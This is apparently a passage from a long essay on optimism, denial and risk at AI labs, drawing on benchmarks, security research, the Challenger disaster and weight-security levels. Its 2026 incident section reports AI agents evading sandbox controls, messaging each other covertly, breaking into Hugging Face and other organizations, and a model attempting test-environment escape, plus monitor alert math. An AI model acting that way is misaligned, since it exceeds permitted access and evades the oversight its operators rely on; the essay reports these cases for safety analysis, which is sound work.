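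In Bénabou's model, both realism and denial spread from an organization's leader to its employees, because the leader's decisions affect the employees' prospects more than the employees' decisions affect the leader's. Bénabou also shows why organizations are inconsistent about dissent. Before any bad news arrives, members may want to protect people who would report it, but once they are in denial, a dissenter threatens the belief that comforts them.

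The model shows how shared denial could arise, but not how often it does. Employees may also keep quiet about a danger they privately recognize because they fear for their jobs, and to an outsider their company would look the same as one in denial. The two problems need different remedies, because protecting whistleblowers would help frightened employees speak but do little for people who sincerely believe that nothing is wrong.

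### Advice from language models

Labs increasingly use language models to plan and assess work, so a consistent tilt in a model's estimates could affect many decisions at once. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such a tilt in 16 models from eight developers. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, projects and health. For each one, they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. The score, which they call skew, is

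skew = probability of success − (100 − probability of failure)

A positive skew here counts as optimistic and a negative one as pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive average skews, from 4.2 points for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for Zhipu's GLM-4.7-flash. The two models with negative averages were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at −7.7.

These scores measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are accurate. The scenarios are invented, so there are no real outcomes to check the answers against. I also think the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are misleading. The formula amounts to adding the two answers and subtracting 100, so swapping the answers gives the same score.

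| Probability of success | Probability of failure | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | +10 |
| 40% | 70% | +10 |
| 70% | 15% | −15 |

The last row is Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, about a startup. The formula scores those answers as pessimistic, though most people would call them hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama note that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini got its positive score by overstating the probability of both outcomes. On average, it gave success a probability of about 57% and failure about 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave success about 43% and failure about 49%.

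The benchmark does show that the wording of a question affects the answer. A model like GPT-5.4-mini overestimates the probability of whichever outcome it is asked about, so a team that asks only whether its safety method will work will get too high a probability of success. People who believe in a project probably ask about success more often, in which case the model's answers would strengthen their optimism. A team can easily check whether the wording is affecting the answer by asking about both success and failure.

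Warning a model about excessive optimism helped only a little. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they count as about a third of its 10-point skew. They tried this on only one model.

The way someone describes a project matters more. Cho and Koshiyama added one favorable or unfavorable sentence to a scenario, for example that a founder had ten years of experience or none. Estimates for the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The favorable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. Some of that increase is reasonable, since experience is relevant, but it means an enthusiastic project summary could change an estimate by more than the average skew of most of the 16 models. When a scenario stated the actual success rate, every model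 repeated it and the skew disappeared. A team that knows how often similar projects succeed should therefore include that rate in the question.

The type of question can even reverse the result. In a small trial, all seven models gave more weight to opportunities than to risks when asked how significant each was, but six became cautious when asked to recommend a course of action. Developers also affect the scores. In Cho and Koshiyama's comparison, the additional training that turns raw models into chat assistants lowered the skew in all five pairs of Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models.

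Consulting several models doesn't necessarily help. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who received advice from groups of AI advisers, warns that they can mistake unanimous advice for reliable advice. Participants were more willing to reconsider when a single adviser dissented. Ten employees who each ask the same model about a release may bring ten similar assessments to a meeting, and their agreement would be little stronger evidence than one assessment.

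### Leaders who warn of catastrophe and still race

Several leaders of AI labs have voiced concern about the danger of AI, which is evidence against the idea that optimists come to lead labs because they underestimate it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that companies must slow the development of their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for a slower pace and accepted that AI could escape human control. But according to Umoh, Amodei's limits depend on the whole industry agreeing to them, and both companies are still competing to build more powerful models.

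The leaders could still be optimists about their own labs, rating the overall danger high but their own company's share of it too low. Research on overplacement gives mixed guidance on whether they do. People tend to underrate themselves against others on hard tasks, and controlling very advanced AI is hard. But they overrate themselves most on moral and subjective qualities, such as being responsible. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because no one has published a study in which the leaders of rival labs estimate the risk from their own company and from each of the others.

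Alternatively, they may be right that others would do worse. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if a careful lab stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a 30% chance of building the decisive system itself, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 10%. The overall risk falls to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. But another competitor may also make everyone hurry. If joining raised the risk at every lab by a quarter, the total would be about 21%, which is worse than if the careful lab had stayed out. A relative increase of about 18% would cancel the benefit.

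The argument therefore depends on how much safer the lab really is and how much it speeds up its rivals. Its leaders have reasons to misjudge both in their own favor, and they may also misjudge the rivals. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, and Britain's bomb project followed. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

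Critics offer a commercial explanation. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, connects the warnings to the companies' planned share listings, the American midterm elections and their wish to influence how governments regulate them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

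Alexander argues that the warnings can't be a sales tactic, because the leaders gave them before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried publicly about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped that they could cooperate instead. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried, even though he would have a reason to encourage fear if it sold AI.

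Researchers outside the companies are also worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. These answers make it very unlikely that companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. Alexander also claims that company leaders are exactly as worried as outsiders, but gives no matching figure for people at the labs to support this.

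This evidence is about why leaders warn about AI, not why they race to build it. A chief executive can sincerely fear AI and still build it because investors expect growth and the work is exciting. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Alexander takes the story from *The New Yorker*. It is one person's memory of a meeting, but it suggests that worry about AI conflicted with commercial ambition inside the company long before the present boom.

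I think the commercial explanation accounts poorly for the warnings but much better for the racing. It is harder to tell whether a lab is overrating itself relative to its rivals (overplacement) or judging them soundly, since in either case it would continue and say that it does so reluctantly. Its response to an enforceable agreement to slow down would be a better test. A leader who races only because others would do worse should accept limits that bind everyone, and should lose interest in staying ahead if a rival's safeguards proved as good as their own.

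Even sincere leaders might fail to reach such an agreement, because the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block a joint action. If a joint slowdown were worth +1 to everyone but required all five labs to agree, there would be a 58% chance that at least one would misjudge its value and refuse.

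## How optimism affects security and accident prevention

Optimism does more harm in security and accident prevention than in research, because a single failure can undo years of success. A researcher can try twenty versions of a method and use the one that works, because the failures do little harm. An attacker can likewise try many ways into a company's systems and needs only one to work, so the defenders have to stop every attempt.

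### Fifty ways in

Suppose an intruder could enter a lab's systems in 50 ways, including employees' accounts, suppliers' connections and forgotten test machines. The security team thinks that each has a 0.5% chance of letting someone in during a given year. If the 50 are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰ = 22%

If the true chance of a breach is 2% at each of the 50 entrances, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. An estimate of 0.5% per entrance, only 1.5 percentage points too low, would put the total at 22%.

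Attackers also look for the weakest point, so a low average risk is little reassurance. If 49 of the 50 entrances each have a 0.5% chance of being breached and the one that everybody forgot has a 20% chance, the average is still below 1%, but the chance that at least one is breached is 37%.

Real entrances are seldom independent. If all 50 rely on one login system and fail only when it does, the yearly chance of a breach drops to 0.5%, but a breach opens all of them. Dependence does more harm when an intruder has to get through several defenses in a row. Three layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through one attempt in 1,000 if they are independent, but one in ten if they rest on the same assumption and fail together.

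### What security managers believe

*Unrealistic optimism on information security management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012) surveyed executives in charge of companies' information systems and found that they underestimated their own vulnerability relative to others'. The bias was larger when they compared themselves with more distant organizations, with which they shared less information. It was also related to how much control they thought they had over threats.

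*I Am Fine but You Are Not* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2005), an earlier survey of computer users by the same researchers, found a similar pattern. It cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies that found a correlation of 0.49 between perceived control and optimistic bias. Security managers may be especially prone to this bias because they choose and run the defenses themselves.

Both surveys share a weakness with other comparative measures, since most companies can be at below-average risk if a few are at very high risk. The executives may also have known too little about distant companies to judge them, which would fit Moore and Healy's explanation of overplacement. A 2004 study that Rhee and colleagues describe used a more reliable test. Interviewers asked 329 adults about their home computers, and technicians then scanned the machines. People underestimated how much malicious software they had and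 overestimated how often they updated their protection.

*Cloud Computing Providers' Unrealistic Optimism regarding IT Security Risks* (Loske, Widjaja and Buxmann, 2013) studied companies that rent out computing over the internet. It reports that the providers significantly underestimated their services' exposure and were less inclined to add protection as a result. Overconfidence about their own control was again a major factor. This study is more relevant to AI labs because it connects the belief to precautions, though not to actual breaches.

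In *Perception deception*, Taylor, Brice and Robinson (2016) show how such a belief can survive inside one company. They interviewed 24 employees of a savings institution over six months, read its internal documents and inspected its offices after hours. The chief executive rated its security at eight out of ten but admitted the rating was "more intuitive" than based on data. Other executives said they were confident because the company had never had a breach and had a strong IT department.

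The IT staff knew the company was less secure than its executives believed. They left remote connections switched on because that was easier than enabling them on request, and they never changed the passwords, so former employees could still have got in. The executives were optimistic partly because nobody had told them about these weaknesses. A single company can't show how common this is, and Taylor and colleagues don't show that the weaknesses led to a theft.

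A clean record was also weaker evidence than the executives thought. Suppose they had considered yearly breach risks of 22% and 64% equally likely. A year without a breach would raise the chance that the lower figure was right from 50% to 68%. If the company noticed only half of its breaches, a year without a known breach would raise it to 57%.

### Challenger

A clean record is even weaker evidence about the risk of rarer disasters. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters.

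The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

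The shuttle had already flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that was about 79% if the engineers' figure was right and nearly 100% if the managers' was, so the record was only weak evidence for the managers' figure. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should have raised the probability of the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%. The shuttle eventually flew 135 times, and two crews died, a rate of about 1 in 68.

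Better evidence was available before the accident. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. In the terms of the planning literature, the officer had taken the outside view, and the officials argued that the shuttle did not belong in the reference class.

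The engineers did not all agree. For the main engines alone, NASA's engineers at the Marshall center estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, while engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000. Technical knowledge alone doesn't explain these differences, since Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engine well but were also judging their own company's product.

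### How warnings become reassurance

Hot gas had damaged the seals on several earlier flights. The design did not allow for this, so the damage was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint. But the shuttle had returned each time, and officials used those flights to argue that the next one would be safe.

On one flight, gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth that an experiment suggested was critical. Officials called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman compared the seal to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because its beams were not supposed to crack at all.

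He found the same drift in the rules for the engines' turbine blades. The usual standard required two sample parts to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to approve. But NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had already found a crack at that running time. Some then proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, a definition under which, Feynman noted, "no engine has yet failed."

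The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Each time a group survives a departure from its own standard, it comes to regard that departure as normal, and a slightly worse one looks like a small step. This can happen without anyone being reckless or unusually optimistic. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress that Vaughan traced the process to the organization's culture, politics and economic pressures as well as to the seal itself.

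Feynman was harsher and thought that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy." He left open whether it did so for itself or for outsiders, which affects the remedy. Seeing the record of other rockets might change the minds of managers who sincerely believe the risk of failure is 1 in 100,000, but those who quote that figure to keep their funding have a reason to ignore the record.

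The pattern also appears in other industries. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX. The subsystem differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. Accident reports like these are biased by hindsight, because investigators already know which warning mattered. NASA's engineers saw many anomalies, most of which did not lead to the loss of a shuttle.

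### Chronic unease

The psychologist James Reason used "chronic unease" to mean wariness that persists even when nothing goes wrong. A manager with this attitude treats a quiet year as a reason to check whether the alarms work. The attitude is compatible with hope about the work itself. A security chief can be confident that her team can protect a system and still assume that the system has an undiscovered flaw. Exercises such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed, are meant to produce the same wariness temporarily.

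The idea is closely related to research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarized what such organizations had in common, including a preoccupation with failure and a habit of letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank. In one well-known story, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on deck. The crew stopped flights until they found it, and the commander publicly praised the sailor.

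The evidence that these habits prevent accidents is fairly weak. Researchers mostly chose organizations with good records and then described them, which risks survivorship bias. If 100 identical plants each had a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, about 36 would have a clean record after 20 years, and visitors could easily mistake their habits for the cause. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American nuclear weapons command, which also had an excellent record, and found a long series of near accidents. Surveys tend to find fewer injuries at workplaces where employees say managers care about safety. But a recent injury can change what employees say, and habits that prevent falls may not prevent explosions.

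The case for unease therefore rests more on reasoning than on outcome data. If people do become complacent after anomalies that don't end in disaster, someone has to keep treating those events as anomalies. Applying this to AI labs requires a further inference, because an aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times, while a lab works with new models every few months.

### How well labs can protect model weights

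A leader who believes that a lab's model weights are secure should specify which attackers they are secure against. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about weight security, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies. It defined five security levels based on which attackers a lab could plausibly stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could plausibly stop |
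|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Weights are valuable to a thief because they contain the result of all the expensive work. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The owner can't take the weights back after a theft. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

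*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study by the security company Irregular, counts 38 distinct types of attack in the study. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study. SecurityWeek quotes RAND's conclusion that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible." A first draft of a standard for the top security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but building a working data center that meets it will take much more work.

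Labs do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that is still roughly right, a lab's staff could truthfully say they had stopped every known attack, yet still be unprepared for the attackers with the most to gain.

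### What went wrong in 2026

The best-documented AI security incidents of 2026 involved the labs' own models rather than foreign spies. In July, during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI, AI agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw signs in late May that an agent was leaving messages on an improvised board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On July 4 the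 agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed.

The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication. They treated the incident as a fault to repair when they needed to investigate it as a warning. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20.

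The sequence resembles the history of the O-rings, where people saw an anomaly, survived it and carried on. It doesn't prove that anyone was too optimistic, because the May observation may never have reached the people who needed it, as happened at the savings institution. OpenAI says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight."

Anthropic's failure is a clearer case of an unchecked assumption. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment.

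Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or watched the tests in real time. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which was safe only if the environment was sealed. Several layers of protection thus depended on the belief that it was sealed, and they failed together. Irregular's involvement also suggests that expertise is not enough to prevent such failures, since its chief executive had helped write the RAND study.

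The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic started looking on July 23 and found all three within a day, so the evidence had been in its records for months. Only six runs were involved, and someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, which shows that a lack of reported incidents can be weak evidence of security. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company disclosed a fourth case in September.

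People can also be the weak point in security. In April, Anthropic investigated a report that a small group of outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release. They reportedly got in through a system for the company's suppliers, partly by using one member's access as a contractor's employee, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

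Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing anonymous sources, that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. The number sounds worse than it is, because some of the episodes come from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, many were unsuccessful attempts, and most are not known to have done any harm. Labs also run so many tests that even rare behavior produces many episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not otherwise solve the task. At that rate, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 attempts.

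Mills reports that some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off because the test was unusual and the company has since improved its controls. They may be right, but students who finished a project late also tended to blame something unusual that would not happen again. Anthropic and Meta have also both reported break-ins by their own models. OpenAI itself treated the danger as ongoing and paused the training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

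The labs' written policies offer limited protection against such optimism. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, much as NASA's certification rules had. However, they scored only documents, and a lab may do more or less than it writes down.

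### What vigilance costs

Wariness leads to false alarms, as the on-call staff at OpenAI probably knew well. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 test runs, ten of which are real escapes. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real, so a person who dismisses every alert will be right more than 99% of the time.

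Most alarms from hospital patient monitors require no action, so nurses learn to respond more slowly, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Better alarms might solve this problem, but telling staff to worry more would not. If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates rechecked all the lab's alerts, about 18 would remain, eight of them real. The lab would miss one more escape, but its staff would have good reason to take each alert seriously.

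Defeatism is also dangerous, because a team that decides protection is hopeless will neglect defenses that work against all but the most capable attackers. Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills that they doubt companies can prevent all problematic behavior by models, and RAND's conclusion about the most capable attackers is just as discouraging. Defeatism is also easy to fall into when a system has many entrances, because securing one of them barely reduces the total risk. If each of 50 entrances has a 2% chance of letting someone in, sealing one completely lowers the total chance of a break-in only from 63.6% to 62.8%. Halving the risk at all 50 lowers it to 39.5%.

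No lab can guard against everything, and some precautions reduce safety as well as costing money. Anthropic sensibly stopped all its hacking tests when it found signs of trouble, but it also uses those tests to learn what safeguards a model needs. A lab has to choose which precautions to take, and optimism distorts the estimates it relies on to choose.

Suppose a breach would cost the lab $40 million, and a program that halves the risk at every entrance costs $6 million a year. If each entrance has a 0.5% chance of letting someone in, the program saves about $4 million a year on average, which is less than it costs. If the chance is 2%, it saves nearly $10 million. An optimist who assumes 0.5% when the true chance is 2% would wrongly reject the program, and a pessimist who makes the opposite mistake would wrongly buy it. But if a stolen model would also do $60 million of harm to people outside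 the lab, the program would be worth its price even at 0.5%.

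## What pessimism does to people who work on AI safety

People can expect a bad outcome and still work hard, as long as they believe that something they do will help. That is the most plausible reading of research on frightening health messages and on students who prepare by imagining failure. The only evidence on AI safety staff themselves is anecdotal and comes from a few public resignations, some essays about morale, and statements by worried people who have stayed.

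### The case for hope

Pessimism can be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose 20 researchers are each trying a different safety method, and each method has an independent 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 33%. If half the researchers decide that the problem is hopeless and leave, the chance falls to 18%. Their leaving brings the pessimists' forecast closer to the truth, even though the problem is no harder.

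Pessimism can also be harder to correct than optimism. A researcher who overrates a method will try it and see it fail, but one who underrates it won't try it and may never learn of the mistake. Cammarata thinks interpretability researchers lost years this way.

Pessimism may lead people to stop working on AI safety, though a bleak forecast alone is not a good reason to stop. A project that lowers the risk of a catastrophe from 90% to 89% prevents as much harm on average as one that lowers it from 10% to 9%. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a forum post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. They may become depressed, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures.

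One campaigner on AI risk in Germany said they had become much less optimistic about influencing the country than they were two years earlier, and found it increasingly hard to get up and try. But disappointing results could explain both the pessimism and the loss of energy, so this account can't show that one caused the other.

### Fear and the belief that action works

Psychologists have studied a related question in experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behavior by describing a danger. Several theories hold that frightened people act on the danger if they think the recommended action would protect them. Otherwise, they may deal with the fear by avoiding the subject or dismissing the message, which resembles the denial in Bénabou's model of organizations.

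Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples totaling about 27,000 people. They compared changes in attitudes, intentions and behavior between people who saw a frightening message and people who saw a milder one or none. They also checked whether the message included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will work.

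| Type of message | Average effect, in standard deviations | Chance that a person who saw it was more persuaded than one in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 58% |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 62% |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 56% |
| Recommending a single action | 0.43 | 62% |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 56% |

The percentages assume the scores follow bell curves. Frightening messages without an efficacy statement still worked, but only about half as well. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, which counts against the strictest version of the theory. They also found that very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

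Efficacy statements reassure people that an action works ("the vaccine prevents tetanus") and that they are able to do it ("you can easily do this"). *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two separately. In 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, fear appeals had a larger effect when they included reassurance that the action works. Reassuring people that they were able to do it made no detectable difference.

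The second result is less certain than the first. Only one study had varied reassurance about the person separately and measured its effect on intentions or behavior. The main analysis also found no clear benefit from messages with both kinds of reassurance, although a smaller set of experiments that varied efficacy information directly found a large benefit. Some health psychologists still argue that threatening messages can backfire on people who feel unable to act.

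If the main finding applies to safety teams, a manager who describes a serious risk should also explain which work would reduce it and why. General encouragement ("you're a brilliant team") might do little. But most of these messages were about health, and about half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's data were of people aged 18 to 22. For roughly four-fifths of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, researchers measured the outcome within a day of the message. Safety researchers hear about the danger for years, and fear appeals are weaker for repeated actions like their work. A health campaign can also recommend a vaccine that is known to work, but nobody can promise a safety researcher that a new method will work.

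### Preparing by imagining failure

Some people seem to work better when they expect things to go badly. These defensive pessimists understate their own chances and think through, in detail, everything that might go wrong. *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation* (Norem, 2008) describes an anxious traveler named Sarah who imagines heavy traffic, a lost suitcase and a canceled hotel reservation. She then leaves early, packs a second copy of her presentation and calls the hotel.

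Earlier research had suggested that anxiety and low expectations make people perform worse. In two experiments reported in *Defensive pessimism* (1986), Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor found that people who used defensive pessimism as a strategy could keep their anxiety from becoming debilitating, and that they performed worse when the experimenters interfered with the strategy. According to Norem's later review, defensive pessimists usually perform about as well as people who expect success and avoid dwelling on what might happen.

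Cheering up defensive pessimists tends to make them perform worse. Norem reports two studies in which researchers improved their mood and their performance fell. In another study, they did worse after relaxing or imagining only good outcomes than after imagining what could go wrong. They seem to treat bad feelings as a signal to work harder, so they lose that signal when they feel better.

A Vanderbilt University thesis, *The Effect of Encouragement on Defensive Pessimism as an Anxiety Amplifier*, failed to reproduce the finding that encouragement disrupts defensive pessimists' performance. Participants solved three sets of 15 anagrams, some of them after encouragement. One thesis doesn't overturn the earlier studies, but the harm from encouragement may be smaller or less reliable than Norem's review suggests.

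Defensive pessimists report more stress than optimists, and in one early study their college grades were slightly lower by the third year. Norem argues that it is fairer to compare them with equally anxious people who don't use defensive pessimism. She and a colleague followed students from their first year of college until a year after graduation. Defensive pessimists and other anxious students began with similar self-esteem, but it rose among the defensive pessimists and fell among the others. The students had chosen their own strategies, so some other difference between the groups could explain this result.

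Defensive pessimists' forecasts are not especially accurate. They expect to do worse than optimists even when they have done equally well in the past. This is consistent with the weak evidence for depressive realism, the idea that depressed people judge things more accurately, although defensive pessimists are not depressed and don't seem to be at much greater risk of depression. A lab could still make good use of their lists of what might go wrong. In two later studies that separated the parts of defensive pessimism, thinking through the task helped people carry out their plans, but the pessimism itself raised their anxiety and hindered them.

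Defensive pessimism seems well suited to safety and security work, where a failure may be serious. During a SARS outbreak, defensive pessimists worried more than optimists did but also took more of the recommended precautions. A tester who imagines ways for a safety evaluation to fail can check for each of them, but if she imagines another company's model destroying humanity, she may find nothing to check. Norem distinguishes defensive pessimism from catastrophizing, in which worry about one situation spreads to the rest of a person's life. Working on AI risk could plausibly lead to either.

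### Dying with dignity and playing to one's outs

AI safety researchers have argued with each other about hope. On April 1, 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in a post that the institute's new strategy was "Death with Dignity." The title was an April Fools' joke, but the pessimism was serious. According to a reply titled *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky argued that humanity is very likely doomed, because making advanced AI safe is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work, and that people should therefore try to raise the log odds of survival by aiming to die with dignity.

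The log odds of survival are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of survival. Suppose a research result doubles the odds. If the chance of survival was 50%, it rises to 67%. If it was 1%, it rises only to about 2%. The log odds go up by 0.69 in both cases, so a person who measures progress this way can feel that the work counted even when the outlook is terrible. The choice of unit doesn't change which action is best, because whatever raises the probability most also raises the log odds most. Its main benefit is to motivation.

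In effect, Yudkowsky proposed keeping the forecast and changing the goal. Someone who thinks survival is unlikely can't honestly expect to save the world, but can succeed at improving the odds. The reply accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument and rejects the last. Its author found the phrase "dying with dignity" demotivating and depressing, but recognized that other people might not. The alternative in the reply's title comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. The player assumes one will come and plays accordingly.

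Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has argued in essays on motivation that people's mood doesn't have to be as grim as the state of the world. His view is close to Adrienne Martin's, that hope requires only that the odds of success be good enough to justify trying.

MIRI kept working, and in its 2024 strategy it said that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research. This is a single organization, but it shows that pessimists can respond by changing their approach. Whether the change was wise depends on whether MIRI's pessimism about the research was justified.

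### When a hopeful view is a conclusion

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who launched a website called AI Optimists in 2023, put the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, describes their case in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. One of their reasons is that developers can adjust a model's internal workings directly during training, which nobody can do with a person. Developers can also run many controlled experiments on a model. Critics reply that a company can have all of a model's weights and still not understand what the model is doing.

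The German campaigner, who is also a novelist, responded that optimism is useful only when the possible loss is small. After publishers rejected three earlier books, the campaigner wrote a fourth, which became a bestseller. Another rejection would have wasted little more than spare time. By the same reasoning, it is reasonable for researchers to be optimistic about a new safety method, but not for a company to be optimistic about controlling superintelligent AI if a mistake could destroy humanity's future.

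Belrose objected that the campaigner had misunderstood the word "optimism." She and Pope meant a belief, based on arguments, that AI is easy to control, while the campaigner had defined it as giving good outcomes more weight than they deserve. Belrose added that safety experts are themselves self-selected, because people who fear AI are more likely to enter the field.

I think Belrose's objection is sound, and anyone who thinks her forecast is wrong has to answer her arguments. The campaigner's point still applies to decisions, because the argument behind a low estimate may be mistaken. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an argument that the risk is 1%, but thinks the risk is 30% if the argument is wrong. Their overall estimate should be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%, and about three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

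### Who leaves and who stays

Nobody appears to have published figures on burnout or turnover among AI safety staff that could test whether hopelessness drives people to quit. The publicly known resignations fit that idea poorly.

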